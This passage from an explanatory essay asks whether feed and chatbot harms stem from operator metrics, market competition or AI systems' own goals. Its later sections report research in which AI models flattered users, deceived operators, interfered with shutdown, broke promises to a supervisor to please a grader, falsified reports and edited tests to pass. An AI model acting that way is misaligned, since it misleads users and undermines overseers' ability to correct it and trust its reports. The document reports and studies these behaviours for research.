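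On X, longer exposure did have some effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. The rise in engagement is what we would expect if the feed follows its operator's metric. The shift in opinion need not have been anyone's goal, and the explanation "it wants to polarise people" again predicts the wrong result.

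### When companies changed the metric

The audits so far compare feeds under a fixed metric. Companies have also changed their metrics, and these changes are closer to the adaptation test because they can separate the metric from what usually goes with it.

When Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned that people would probably spend less time on the site. The company was giving up some of that time to get more of another kind of engagement. As described earlier, posts that provoked outrage gained reach, as we would expect from a formula that heavily rewarded reshares and comments. Part of the change came from people changing what they posted. According to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, one political party in Poland estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even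 mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. Testing the ranker on posts written before the change would not have revealed this shift.

According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers proposed repairing the feed by removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts about politics and health, but an employee's notes record that Zuckerberg would not extend it to other subjects if it materially reduced the new metric. The notes are unusually direct evidence for attributing the goal to the operator, because they record the company's rule for the decision before it was made.

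A smaller change to the formula seems to have reduced harm without reducing engagement. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It lowered the weight of the angry face in stages, to zero in September 2020. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. So the feed followed the new weight, and the anger had apparently not been necessary for engagement. But the company took three years to find this out, and a company that makes such a change late may still be indifferent to the harm.

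YouTube made its most important change in 2012, when it began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that they clicked on. People may click on a video because of a misleading title and then stop watching, so the new metric should have reduced clicks on such videos and made long videos more valuable. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted this drop, which suggests that it had chosen watch time over views and was not pursuing every kind of engagement.

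In early 2019, after heavy criticism, YouTube said it would reduce "recommendations of borderline content and content that could misinform users in harmful ways", according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. The Markup reported that the videos stayed on the site, so any change in how often people watched them had to come mainly from the recommendations. YouTube claimed that watch time for such videos fell by 50% to 70%.

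If the trained ranker had been pursuing watch time by any available means, we might have expected it to promote similar videos that YouTube's filter had missed. The claimed drop suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, but the figure is the company's own and covers only videos it had identified as borderline. The change also limits what we can learn from the YouTube studies. All three experiments used recommendations from after 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody can recreate the earlier system to test it. YouTube may have recommended much more extreme videos in 2016, which would not be surprising on the operator view, since the company was using different rules then.

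Demoting sensational content does not always reduce engagement. Goodrow also wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. A ranker that maximised watch time would have demoted them without the company's intervention. YouTube's ranker apparently did not account for how these videos reduced watch time in the long run, which fits its reputation for optimising over short periods.

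### X's published weights

X's code makes it possible to predict what a change will do before looking at the feed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) treats the model's predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement. Only the forecasts can be checked against what users do.

In the 2023 code, a predicted reply could count for as much as 27 likes. With the weights X published in August 2026, it counts for about 10. For the user with 93 likes and 7 replies, the replies' share of the score falls from 67% to 43%. The boost for mutual follows raises the reply weight again, but only for people to whom users are presumably less likely to reply in anger.

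In the X post about ragebait that 404 Media quoted, Nikita Bier also confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, and called the reply predictor the largest contributor to the problem. Epstein and colleagues proposed the same explanation, but Bier could see the company's data. His estimate of how much the boost helped is harder to assess, because X did not publish a measurement. X has also replaced the model behind the predictions since 2023, so simply comparing old and new feeds would not isolate the effect of the weights.

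Repeating the 2024 audit would be a good way to test whether the reply weight caused the mismatch with users' values. If it did, the correlation of −0.23 for Democrats should have moved towards zero, especially for people who used to reply to posts they disagreed with. If the correlation hasn't changed, either replies were not the main cause or the model has kept the old pattern from its training data. X could tell which by applying the old and new weights to the same predictions for different groups of users.

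### GPT-4o and the reward for being liked

Chatbots have metrics too. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised poor ideas and encouraged users in their anger or in impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not want this effect and started to withdraw the update four days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how an update had made its model more sycophantic. It trains each update with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened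 its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and has a 0.6 chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer gets 0.6 from the main reward and has a 0.9 chance of a thumbs-up. If w is the weight on the thumbs-up, the totals are:

frank answer: 0.8 + 0.6w

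flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

Training favours the flattering answer when the weight w is greater than about 0.67. At a weight of 0.5, the frank answer still scores higher, by 1.10 to 1.05, but at 1 the flattering answer leads by 1.5 to 1.4. An engineer who raised the weight to make the model more helpful might see no problem until it passed 0.67.

Nobody had to intend flattery for this to happen. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. It was enough that users who rated answers liked being agreed with, as the simulated users did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues described earlier, and that engineers treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer, which it often is.

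OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem either. The automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Since people had already rewarded the model for answers they liked, the A/B tests were likely to have the same fault as that reward. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among the tests it used to decide on a release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

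If OpenAI wanted its chatbot to flatter people, we would not expect it to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days. If OpenAI launches whatever scores well in its tests, we would expect the release, but to explain the withdrawal we must also assume that the company reacts to public criticism. To test whether GPT-4o itself sought approval, we could tell a frozen copy that a certain user gives a thumbs-down to praise, without asking it to be blunt. A model that sought approval should become more critical with that user, while a model with a habit of flattery should keep flattering them.

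OpenAI responded by saying it would add evaluations for sycophancy to its release process and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good.

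## Whether the outcome survives a change of model or company

Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI all changed what their systems produced by changing a metric. If competition caused the outcome, such changes would not last, because rivals would push the company back towards its old feed. If the outcome came from the way people follow each other and share posts, changing the ranking would make little difference. In either case, a new model or a new owner would leave users with much the same feed.

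### Simulated social networks

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulated social network in which the language model GPT-4o-mini plays all 500 users. Each user has a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users write posts about news headlines, repost each other's posts and decide whom to follow.

The network soon developed some of the problems of real ones. About 92% of follows stayed within the user's own political group. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and users with more extreme views had slightly more followers than others. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, their basic feed includes a simple one. Half of its ten posts come from accounts the user follows, and the other half come from strangers, with the software more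 likely to pick posts that have many reposts.

Their chronological version, which shows the strangers' posts in time order, is a better test. The Gini coefficients in the table measure inequality, from 0 if all users have the same amount to 1 if one user has all of it.

| | Basic feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
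| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Tendency to follow one's own side | Strong | No weaker |
| Link between extreme views and influence | Weak | Stronger |

The concentration of attention therefore depended heavily on ranking, but the political separation did not. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed on X and also finds that attention spreads more evenly across accounts, though users engage less overall. Of the six changes Larooij and Törnberg tried, promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced political separation the most, but 87% of follows were still within the same political group.

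The separation may reflect language models more than social networks. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) asked six language models to choose friends for made-up people, and all six exaggerated how much people favor friends who share their politics. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with two other models, but changing models would not remove a bias that they all share.

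The bias varies between models. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compared networks generated by five models with what survey respondents reported about their friends and family. Three models separated Democrats from Republicans too sharply, while the other two mainly gave people too few Republican friends.

Even the layout of a prompt can change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Presenting the same persona in a different format changed one model's rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points and another's by only 1.

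Simulations with simpler users avoid this problem. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users fixed rules for sharing and liking posts. It compared a chronological feed with one that ranks posts by popularity, on networks modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and scored the quality of posts from −1 to +1.

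On the Reddit-like network, where posts stay within communities, the ranking made no detectable difference. But users there saw only 0.8% of posts under either system, so the ranking could have little effect. On the TikTok-like network, where any post can reach anyone, popularity ranking reduced the average quality of what users saw from 0.38 to 0.03. A few early posts received nearly all the attention, and their quality was a matter of luck. In ten runs with the same settings, average quality ranged from −0.24 to +0.44. If we restarted such a platform under new owners, we should expect attention to be just as concentrated, but on different posts.

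### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting American users to keep their ranked feeds or switch to chronological ones for about three months around the 2020 presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

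Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises the results:

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Time on the platform, likes, comments and reshares | Lower |
| Content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook | Up by more than two thirds |
| Uncivil content on Facebook | Down by almost half |
| Content from like-minded sources on Facebook | Down from 53.7% to 48.1% |
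| Content from sources on the other side on Facebook | Down from 20.7% to 18.7% |
| Polarisation, knowledge of the election, turnout | No significant difference |

The ranking affected what people saw and how long they stayed, but it did not measurably change their attitudes. Two related experiments also found no measurable effect on attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and measured eight political attitudes. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%.

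Polarisation that survives a change of feed need not be caused by competition or network structure, because the feed may have had little to do with it. Americans also get their political views from family, television and many other sources, and three months is a short time to change them.

A feed's effects can also last after it is switched off. In their experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranked feed off did not reverse the conservative shift in views that came with switching it on. Users had started following conservative activists while they had the ranked feed, and they kept following them afterwards.

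The 2020 experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Everyone else, including politicians and publishers, still had good reason to write posts that did well in the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment could not measure how ranking changes what people post. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* similarly objects that the studies do not directly address the main criticism of social media, which is that optimising for engagement rewards divisive content. If the Polish party that switched to negative posts was right about Facebook's formula, part of the formula's effect would have reached users with chronological feeds too.

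Another criticism is that Meta had altered the ranked feed used as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the reach of untrustworthy news. The paper also reports that, in a separate dataset, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during that period.

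Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed would have had only about 22% less than the chronological one (0.59 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment.

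These emergency changes are also evidence that the company had a choice. Meta could evidently run a feed with less misinformation for months without collapsing. Bagchi and colleagues cite some employees who said it later dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth. Meta may have thought, however, that it would lose users in the long run if it kept the safer feed.

### Language models that compete for an audience

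*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for approval makes language models less honest. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

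The trained models won more often against their original versions. The table gives the share of the models' outputs that another language model, GPT-4o, flagged for problems before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
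| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking number is a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The disinformation rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The rise is still a concern because El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%.

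The two models faced the same audience, so comparing them is a small test of whether the outcome survives a change of model. On social media disinformation, the models began 6.1 percentage points apart and ended 0.7 apart, as we would expect if the audience's preferences, not the model, determined the outcome. On the sales and election measures, however, the gap stayed about the same or grew.

The results also changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by a biography. Misrepresentation in sales and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average across the models and training methods. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. El and Zou acknowledge that the effect's strength depends on the audience and the problem measured.

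El and Zou also tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This makes it more plausible that the simulated customers resembled real ones, but people did not judge the political or social media posts. El and Zou note that real users might also know when a post is false and punish it. They validated GPT-4o's judgements on only 20 examples for each problem, too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent. Some of the rates in the table are that low, although errors could explain the increases only if they became more common after training.

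In the experiment, each model competed only against another version of its own text during training, and a company without rivals could train a model the same way. The results are therefore stronger evidence that optimising for an audience's approval can reduce honesty than that market competition reduces it.

### Selection through product changes

An operator's A/B tests also select whatever does well with an audience, and they do so far more often than markets eliminate companies. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and several others each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. At Google and at Microsoft's Bing, 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results. At that rate, one company could make a thousand or more successful changes a year. Large social platforms close only once every few years. Vine closed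 in 2017 and Google+ in 2019.

A simple model shows what many small choices can do. Suppose a company's engineers propose changes whose effects on engagement and outrage, measured in standard deviations, each follow a bell curve centred on zero. The two effects have a correlation of 0.3, so changes that raise engagement tend to raise outrage a little. The company keeps every change that raises engagement and never looks at outrage.

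The kept changes are the upper half of the bell curve for engagement, and the average of that half is √(2/π), or about 0.80. On average, a change's effect on outrage is 0.3 times its effect on engagement, so each kept change raises outrage by

0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

Neither the ranking model nor any engineer is aiming at outrage. The pattern would be hard to notice in individual changes, because about 60% of the kept changes raise outrage and 40% lower it. But if the effects are independent and add up, 100 kept changes raise outrage by about 24 standard deviations, and the chance of any increase is over 99%.

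Outrage would keep rising even if the company replaced the ranking model halfway through, or all the engineers, as long as it kept the same launch rule and the new proposals had the same correlation between their effects on engagement and outrage. If that correlation changed to −0.3, the same rule would reduce outrage by 0.24 per kept change. Engagement would keep rising in both cases. By the adaptation test, the launch process is therefore directed towards engagement, and outrage is a side effect.

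Real tests are less precise. If half of the variation in measured engagement were noise, outrage would rise by only about 0.17 per kept change. We also do not know the true correlation. Engagement did not fall when Facebook cut the angry-face weight or when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, which suggests that the correlation is weak or negative for some kinds of change.

The company could also choose a different launch rule:

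| The company keeps a change if | Share of changes it keeps | Average effect on engagement | Average effect on outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises engagement | 50% | +0.80 | +0.24 |
| Its effect on engagement is more than 0.3 times its effect on outrage | 50% | +0.76 | 0 |
| It raises engagement and does not raise outrage | 20% | +0.69 | −0.69 |

The middle rule stops the rise in outrage and reduces the growth of engagement by only about 5%. It works because many proposals raise engagement without raising outrage, and the company can choose more of those. The strictest rule slows engagement growth much more, mainly because the company rejects most of its proposals. In this model, a company that could measure outrage could therefore stop the drift with little loss of engagement growth, and only strong competition would justify not doing so.

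### How strong competition between platforms is

The 2020 experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that a less engaging feed loses users' time to rivals. According to Iyer, people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. That was an extra 2.2 and 5.6 hours over the whole study, or about five minutes a day in total. Companies do face pressure to keep their feeds engaging, but this experiment could not show whether people would eventually have left altogether or stayed because their friends had the same feed.

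Large companies can survive a moderate loss. In late 2017, Facebook showed people fewer viral videos, which by its own estimate reduced time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. The company remained very profitable. A smaller company with less money might not have been able to afford this.

The spread of short videos is a better example of an outcome that survives the loss of a company. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had around 200 million users there. Within days, the Indian company ShareChat launched Moj, a similar app with an endless feed of short videos. Instagram brought its own version, Reels, to India in July, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. Reels and Shorts then spread to countries where TikTok was still available.

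Critch's idea of a process that does not depend on its participants would predict this. But the ban removed one company and left its users, video format and rivals' business models in place, so we cannot tell which of these mattered most. It also does not follow that every feature of TikTok's feed would have returned, because two apps can show endless short videos and differ in how much anger or misinformation they promote.

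Products that tried to limit how much people used them have often struggled. Path, a social network that opened in 2010, at first limited each user to 50 friends. It closed in 2018. BeReal asked its users to post one unedited photo a day, at a time they could not predict. It became very popular in 2022 but then lost many users, and it added advertising after the games company Voodoo bought it in 2024.

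Such failures are weak evidence on their own, because most new apps fail, including many that try to hold people's attention for as long as possible. Vine had short, looping videos years before TikTok and still closed. But Wikipedia has survived for over two decades without trying to maximise the time people spend on it. It relies on donations rather than advertising, so it has less to gain from keeping readers longer.

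### Selection, imitation and a shared business model

Platforms can become similar without users abandoning the ones that are different, because managers may copy a successful rival before losing any users. TikTok copied BeReal's daily photo in 2022 under the name TikTok Now, then dropped it the following year, presumably because it did not do well enough by TikTok's own measures. Copying can therefore spread many features, and companies then use their own metrics to decide which ones to keep.

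Platforms may also resemble each other because they earn money in the same way. Two companies that sell advertising each have a reason to keep people on their apps longer, even if they share no users and have never seen each other's product. A company with no competitors would have the same reason.

These explanations lead to different predictions about regulation:

| Change | If users leave calmer feeds | If companies copy the leader | If advertising rewards attention |
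|---|---|---|---|
| A rule makes one large platform calmer | Users move to its rivals, and what people see changes little overall | Rivals may become calmer too, if the platform still does well | The platform looks for other ways to hold attention, and its rivals do not change |
| The same rule covers every platform | Feeds become calmer and stay that way | Feeds become calmer and stay that way | Every platform looks for other ways to hold attention |
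| Platforms earn a fixed subscription fee instead of advertising revenue | Feeds change little, because companies still have to keep their users | Feeds change if the leader's feed does | Companies have less reason to maximise time, as long as people keep subscribing |

All three causes can operate at once, but the table helps explain why a reform might fail. If users leave calmer feeds, a rule for a single company is too narrow. If advertising is the main cause, even an industry-wide rule may only move the problem to a feature the rule does not mention.

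Meta's settlement with the states makes it possible to compare the predictions, because its daily cap on children's time covers Facebook and Instagram but not TikTok, YouTube or Snapchat. If competition for users is strong, children who reach the cap should spend much of the lost time on those three apps, and Meta should press for the same cap on its rivals. If imitation matters more, some rivals may introduce their own caps without a court order. If the advertising model is the main cause, Meta should try to earn more from the remaining minutes, for example by showing more advertisements, even if few children move to a rival.

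## Whether "AI seeks power" predicts what AI systems do

Competition can affect who makes a company's decisions as well as what its feed shows. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as sending emails and placing orders, now controls a purchasing budget that used to belong to a manager. Someone might describe this as "AI seeks power", but it could have happened in three different ways. The model may have worked to get the budget because money would help it achieve some goal of its own. The company's executives may have wanted more power for themselves and replaced a manager who kept refusing their orders. Or the model may have gained power without anyone seeking it, because rival companies' agents place orders within seconds and a company that waits a day for a manager's approval misses the best prices.

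One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if every model were perfectly obedient, doing what its operator intends and nothing else:

| Reading of "AI seeks power" | Prediction if models were perfectly obedient |
|---|---|
| Trained models pursue power | Models take control only where their operators want them to |
| Companies and states use AI to gain power | They continue, and probably find it easier |
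| Competition moves decisions to AI systems | The handover continues, and may speed up, because companies trust obedient models with more |

Obedience makes the second problem worse because people in power have always depended on others who can refuse. If an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With obedient agents in those posts, the chance is 100%. The goal in this case belongs to whoever gives the order, so a new leader with different aims would use the same agents differently.

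Only the first reading requires the model to have a goal. The earlier theorems about power show that power is useful for many goals, but they don't show whether training gives a model any goal. We need evidence about the models themselves to determine that.

### What went wrong with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on the goals of AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This looked like an invented compound word, but she might have been naming the water and the bird separately.

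The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs instead of noting only the impressive ones, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. An ape could produce such a sentence without knowing any grammar, by making food-related signs until someone handed over the food.

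Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. They object to its reliance on anecdotes, its lack of control conditions and its use of mentalistic language without good reason. They also distinguish a model's capability from its propensity. If researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and it deceives someone, they have shown that it can deceive people, but not that it would without that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously.

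In tests by several research groups, models have sometimes deceived their operators or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether the interference is a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the instructions in one well-known test were ambiguous because they asked the model both to finish its tasks and to allow a shutdown. The models they tested complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. But Summerfield and colleagues cite a report in which models sometimes prevented a shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to.

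A model may ignore a clear instruction because training taught it to give finishing a task more weight than almost anything else, rather than because it is trying to survive. The title of a later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), suggests this explanation. The test described earlier, in which another program finishes the work after the shutdown, could help distinguish the two explanations.

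### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. For coding tasks, the grader may be an automated set of tests. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that tries to please them behaves like a model that tries to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by giving models false beliefs about their grader.

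The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these demands are swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate an example from them.

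Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows what different kinds of model would do, followed by how often the o3 copies broke their promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A model that follows the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
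| A model that follows the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| A model with a fixed habit | Does the same in both cases | Does the same in both cases |
| o3, early in training | 40% | 24% |
| o3, late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved much more like a model that follows the grader. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned what the leadership wanted, and the model then chose what the grader would reward. The early and late versions differed in a similar way in a second test, where models could falsify reports.

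Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences was important because models can generalize from one authority to another. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about only one authority at a time, and the models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would support the law.

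The experiments also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and the fictional law than earlier versions did. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between two of the other authorities. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, those differences should have grown as well.

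This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which a frozen copy of a model receives new information about the effects of its actions. The copies of o3 were not frozen, because training on the documents changed their parameters. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the information in the prompt because capable models may recognise it as a test and do what they think the testers want. But nobody rewarded the copies for breaking promises during this training, so "it does what it believes the grader rewards" predicts the late version's behaviour better than "it has a habit of breaking promises".

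The method also worked on models whose training was known. The researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and usually identified whom each was trained to please, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

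The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the tendency, or the method may need adjusting for each model. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this ambiguity would make a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

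Seeking a good score is different from seeking power. A model that only wants a good score has no reason to resist a shutdown if it believes the grader rewards shutting down. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also seek good scores to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, and their measure does not distinguish these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the simpler motive, wanting only the score. A model with a hidden long-term goal must keep working out that a good score serves that goal, and it may lose this extra reasoning if training never requires it.

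### Agents that pick up useless keys

If power is useful for many goals, an agent might gather resources because it has worked out that they will help, or it might do so out of habit. An experiment with a small language model illustrates the difference.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction.

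In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. Of the steps it took that were not on a shortest route, 75% led towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67% of attempts.

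Someone who saw only the grids with doors would have good evidence that the model wanted the key as a means of reaching the goal. That explanation fails for the attempts without a door in which the model went out of its way to get the key. The 67% is weaker evidence, because taking a key on an equally short route doesn't make the trip longer. Keys usually open something in stories and games, and the model may have learned to collect them without checking whether they are useful. An agent that collects passwords or money could do so for the same reason, and might be just as dangerous, but we would expect it to collect them even when they could not help with anything it was trying to do.

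Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and some of the steps it was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This helps explain its mistakes, because a model that moves the wrong way may have the right goal but a wrong map. Its behaviour alone would then make it look less goal-directed than it is.

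Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something more like a goal in a model that writes computer code. They looked for an internal state that forms before the model acts, lasts while it acts and can lead to the same result by different means. They gave the model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. The activity of 122 of its attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, usually let them predict its next action several steps before it began.

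When researchers copied this activity from a Python run into a C++ run, the model usually began the same task in C++. Since the code differs between the two languages, the activity must represent the task and not just the next few words.

However, the model did not seem to maintain this goal on its own. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with what it has already written, and continues with whatever is missing. When they changed what these attention heads read from the instructions, the model switched to a different task. This is a real pattern of pursuing goals, but the goals come from the user's prompt. We would also expect a system that seeks power to keep pursuing a task when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and the models they studied did not do this reliably.

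### Which tendencies training spreads

Training can make a tendency more common even if nobody rewards it directly. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a way to measure the training pressures that do this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where copies resemble their originals, the equation is:

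change in the average trait = covariance of success and the trait / average success

Suppose a model's reasoning mentions the grader in 20% of its attempts at a coding task. These attempts pass the tests 70% of the time, and the others pass 50% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 54 pass, and 14 of those mention the grader. If the next version of the model learned only from the successful attempts, its reasoning would mention the grader 26% of the time (14 out of 54). The Price equation gives the same increase of about 0.06, which is the covariance between mentioning the grader and passing (0.032) divided by the average success rate (0.54). The tests reward only working code, but mentions of the grader still become more common because attempts that include them pass more often.

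*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates this with a simple simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A trait that was not part of the reward still became more common when it was positively correlated with the reward, and less common when the correlation was negative. Outrage spread for the same reason in the earlier example of a company that keeps every change that raises engagement.

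How common a tendency is before reinforcement learning also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the results of this training from how often a behaviour occurs beforehand and how much reward it brings compared with the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the method predicted gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. It could also predict whether a given reward would make a particular misbehaviour more or less common.

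A made-up example shows why both quantities are needed. Suppose each batch of training data raises the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.02, where p is the behaviour's probability. After 300 batches, a behaviour that began at 1% reaches 80%. One that began at one in a million reaches only 0.04%, even though it earned the same reward.

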